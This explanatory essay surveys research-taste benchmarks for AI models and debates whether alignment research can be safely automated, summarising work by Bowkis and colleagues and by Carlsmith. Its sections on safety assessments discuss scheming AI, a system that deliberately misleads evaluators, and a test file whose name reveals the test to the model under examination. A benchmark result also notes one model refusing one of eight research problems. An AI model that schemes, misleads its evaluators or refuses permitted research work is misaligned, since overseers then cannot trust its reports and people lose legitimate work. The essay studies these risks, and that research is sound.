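Scientists often use "research taste" to mean a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Part of it can be tested without asking anyone for reasons, even though it sounds like a typical unexplained judgement.

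*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or predicting which answers people will prefer. The model under test, the Researcher, could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported back. Each run could use 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Every problem had a numerical score, so the test could measure how quickly a Researcher reached a good result. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach some score and a model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste by this measure.

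They also recruited 24 people with relevant research experience. At least two attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was used for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the eight problems, scored 2.3 (margin of error about 1.2 to 4.4). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

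The experts still did some things better. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a result was luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions, and it found no components new to the literature. But the human solutions contained none either, so the problems may not have required any.

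TasteVal also gives researchers a reliable score to aim at, which they often lack. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the experiment with two older models and hid how the work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. The models almost always made up their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score badly. Judging what a test measures is the last task in the table, and Opus 4.5 got it wrong with no way to find out during the run.

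The study leaves out the choice of problem. *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) scores decisions whose value appears only later. It takes a point in a project where a model could have taken either of two paths, follows both to the end, and checks whether the model under test picks the better one without seeing the results. This works for projects that finish in a reasonable time, but it would be impractical to run two competing research programmes for ten years to grade one decision.

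### What a safety assessment needs

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving are less hopeful about alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to show that the next system is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are not sabotaging it.

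Their first reason is that developers can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as its answers to questions designed to test honesty or the behaviour of a weaker model, and judge how much these reveal. These judgements are fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues expect many of them to be systematically wrong. Ordinary AI tests have a similar problem. A test of "intelligence", for example, can produce precise scores that have little to do with intelligence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on tests for language models and called for stronger evidence that the tests measure what they are supposed to.

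Scientists in other fields have made bad judgements too, but later experiments usually exposed the errors. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

AIs that do research could make such mistakes harder to find, because training on reviewers' approval favours errors that reviewers miss, and because some errors will be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a file name that would reveal the test to the system being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

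### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if each piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

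Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's results are twice as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on one theory, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case they would have come out the same way whether or not the system was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

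Reviewers can notice that two papers use the same technique, but they are less likely to notice that the AI systems behind the papers learned the same blind spot from the same training data, or that the reviewers themselves share a bias. Three papers may also depend on each other even though no two of them do. For example, if two coins are tossed, the result of the first toss, the result of the second, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. The developers could keep the dependencies simple by basing the assessment on a few important papers, but if an AI system chooses those papers, the developers have to trust its choice.

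Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the need for judgement. One of those questions might be how much researchers can learn about the next system from an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that uses the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting helps if each smaller question is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

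Someone also has to combine the answers. This is simple if the argument is a chain of deductions, but in a safety assessment each answer is a probability, and the answers depend on each other in complicated ways. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing oversight method handles this satisfactorily. A debater can point out that ten papers share a theory, just as Alice can point out that a fever would explain everything odd about the letter, but this doesn't help with dependencies that neither debater has noticed.

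### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues discuss the alternative of training AI systems on related tasks that people can grade, and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, developers may want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't grade such experiments reliably, but they can train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which may teach it what makes models behave honestly.

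TasteVal gives some idea of how well current models predict the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

But a system that perfectly predicts the results of honesty tests has learned only what happens in those tests. If they measure honesty poorly, the system may be no better at designing a good test. Developers also can't check whether its skill has transferred to the harder task unless they can grade that task, which they couldn't do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will transfer, or they could grade the harder task with a method such as debate, which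 would bring back the problems with debate.

They suggest studying this on tasks that experts can grade and laypeople can't, or on finished research projects that a model has not seen. Researchers know the answer in both cases, so they can check whether training on easier tasks or holding a debate leads to it.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about the same approach. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it will also manage level 3, provided it isn't deliberately misleading them. He also wants to start with research that is easier to evaluate. Some alignment work aims to improve a number, and much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. AI systems could do a lot of that work first, including experiments on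 debate itself, and the results could help people evaluate the conceptual research that worries him most.

He doubts that splitting a task or holding a debate can make up for ignorance, however great. A large team of online workers with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how small the pieces they were given. But he thinks developers can aim lower, because they need AI research only as good as that of the best human experts, which is easier to evaluate than research far beyond that level.

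A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought alignment would remain harder to evaluate than capabilities. In the commenter's view, companies can eventually tell whether they have made AI more capable by looking at something like revenue, but they can evaluate alignment only with human judgement that may be faulty. Carlsmith partly agrees. He writes that a case for trusting even a human-level AI researcher would involve conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

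Carlsmith sees the same difficulty as Bowkis and colleagues but expects it to arise later, after ordinary experiments have taken developers a long way without much new conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues find unexplained judgements within the experiments themselves, in choices about which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to read the result. If they are right, moving from level 2 to level 3 physics problems is a poor guide, because all those problems have answers that someone can check. Developers deciding whether a set of honesty tests justifies releasing a system may not know the outcome of any earlier decision of that kind.
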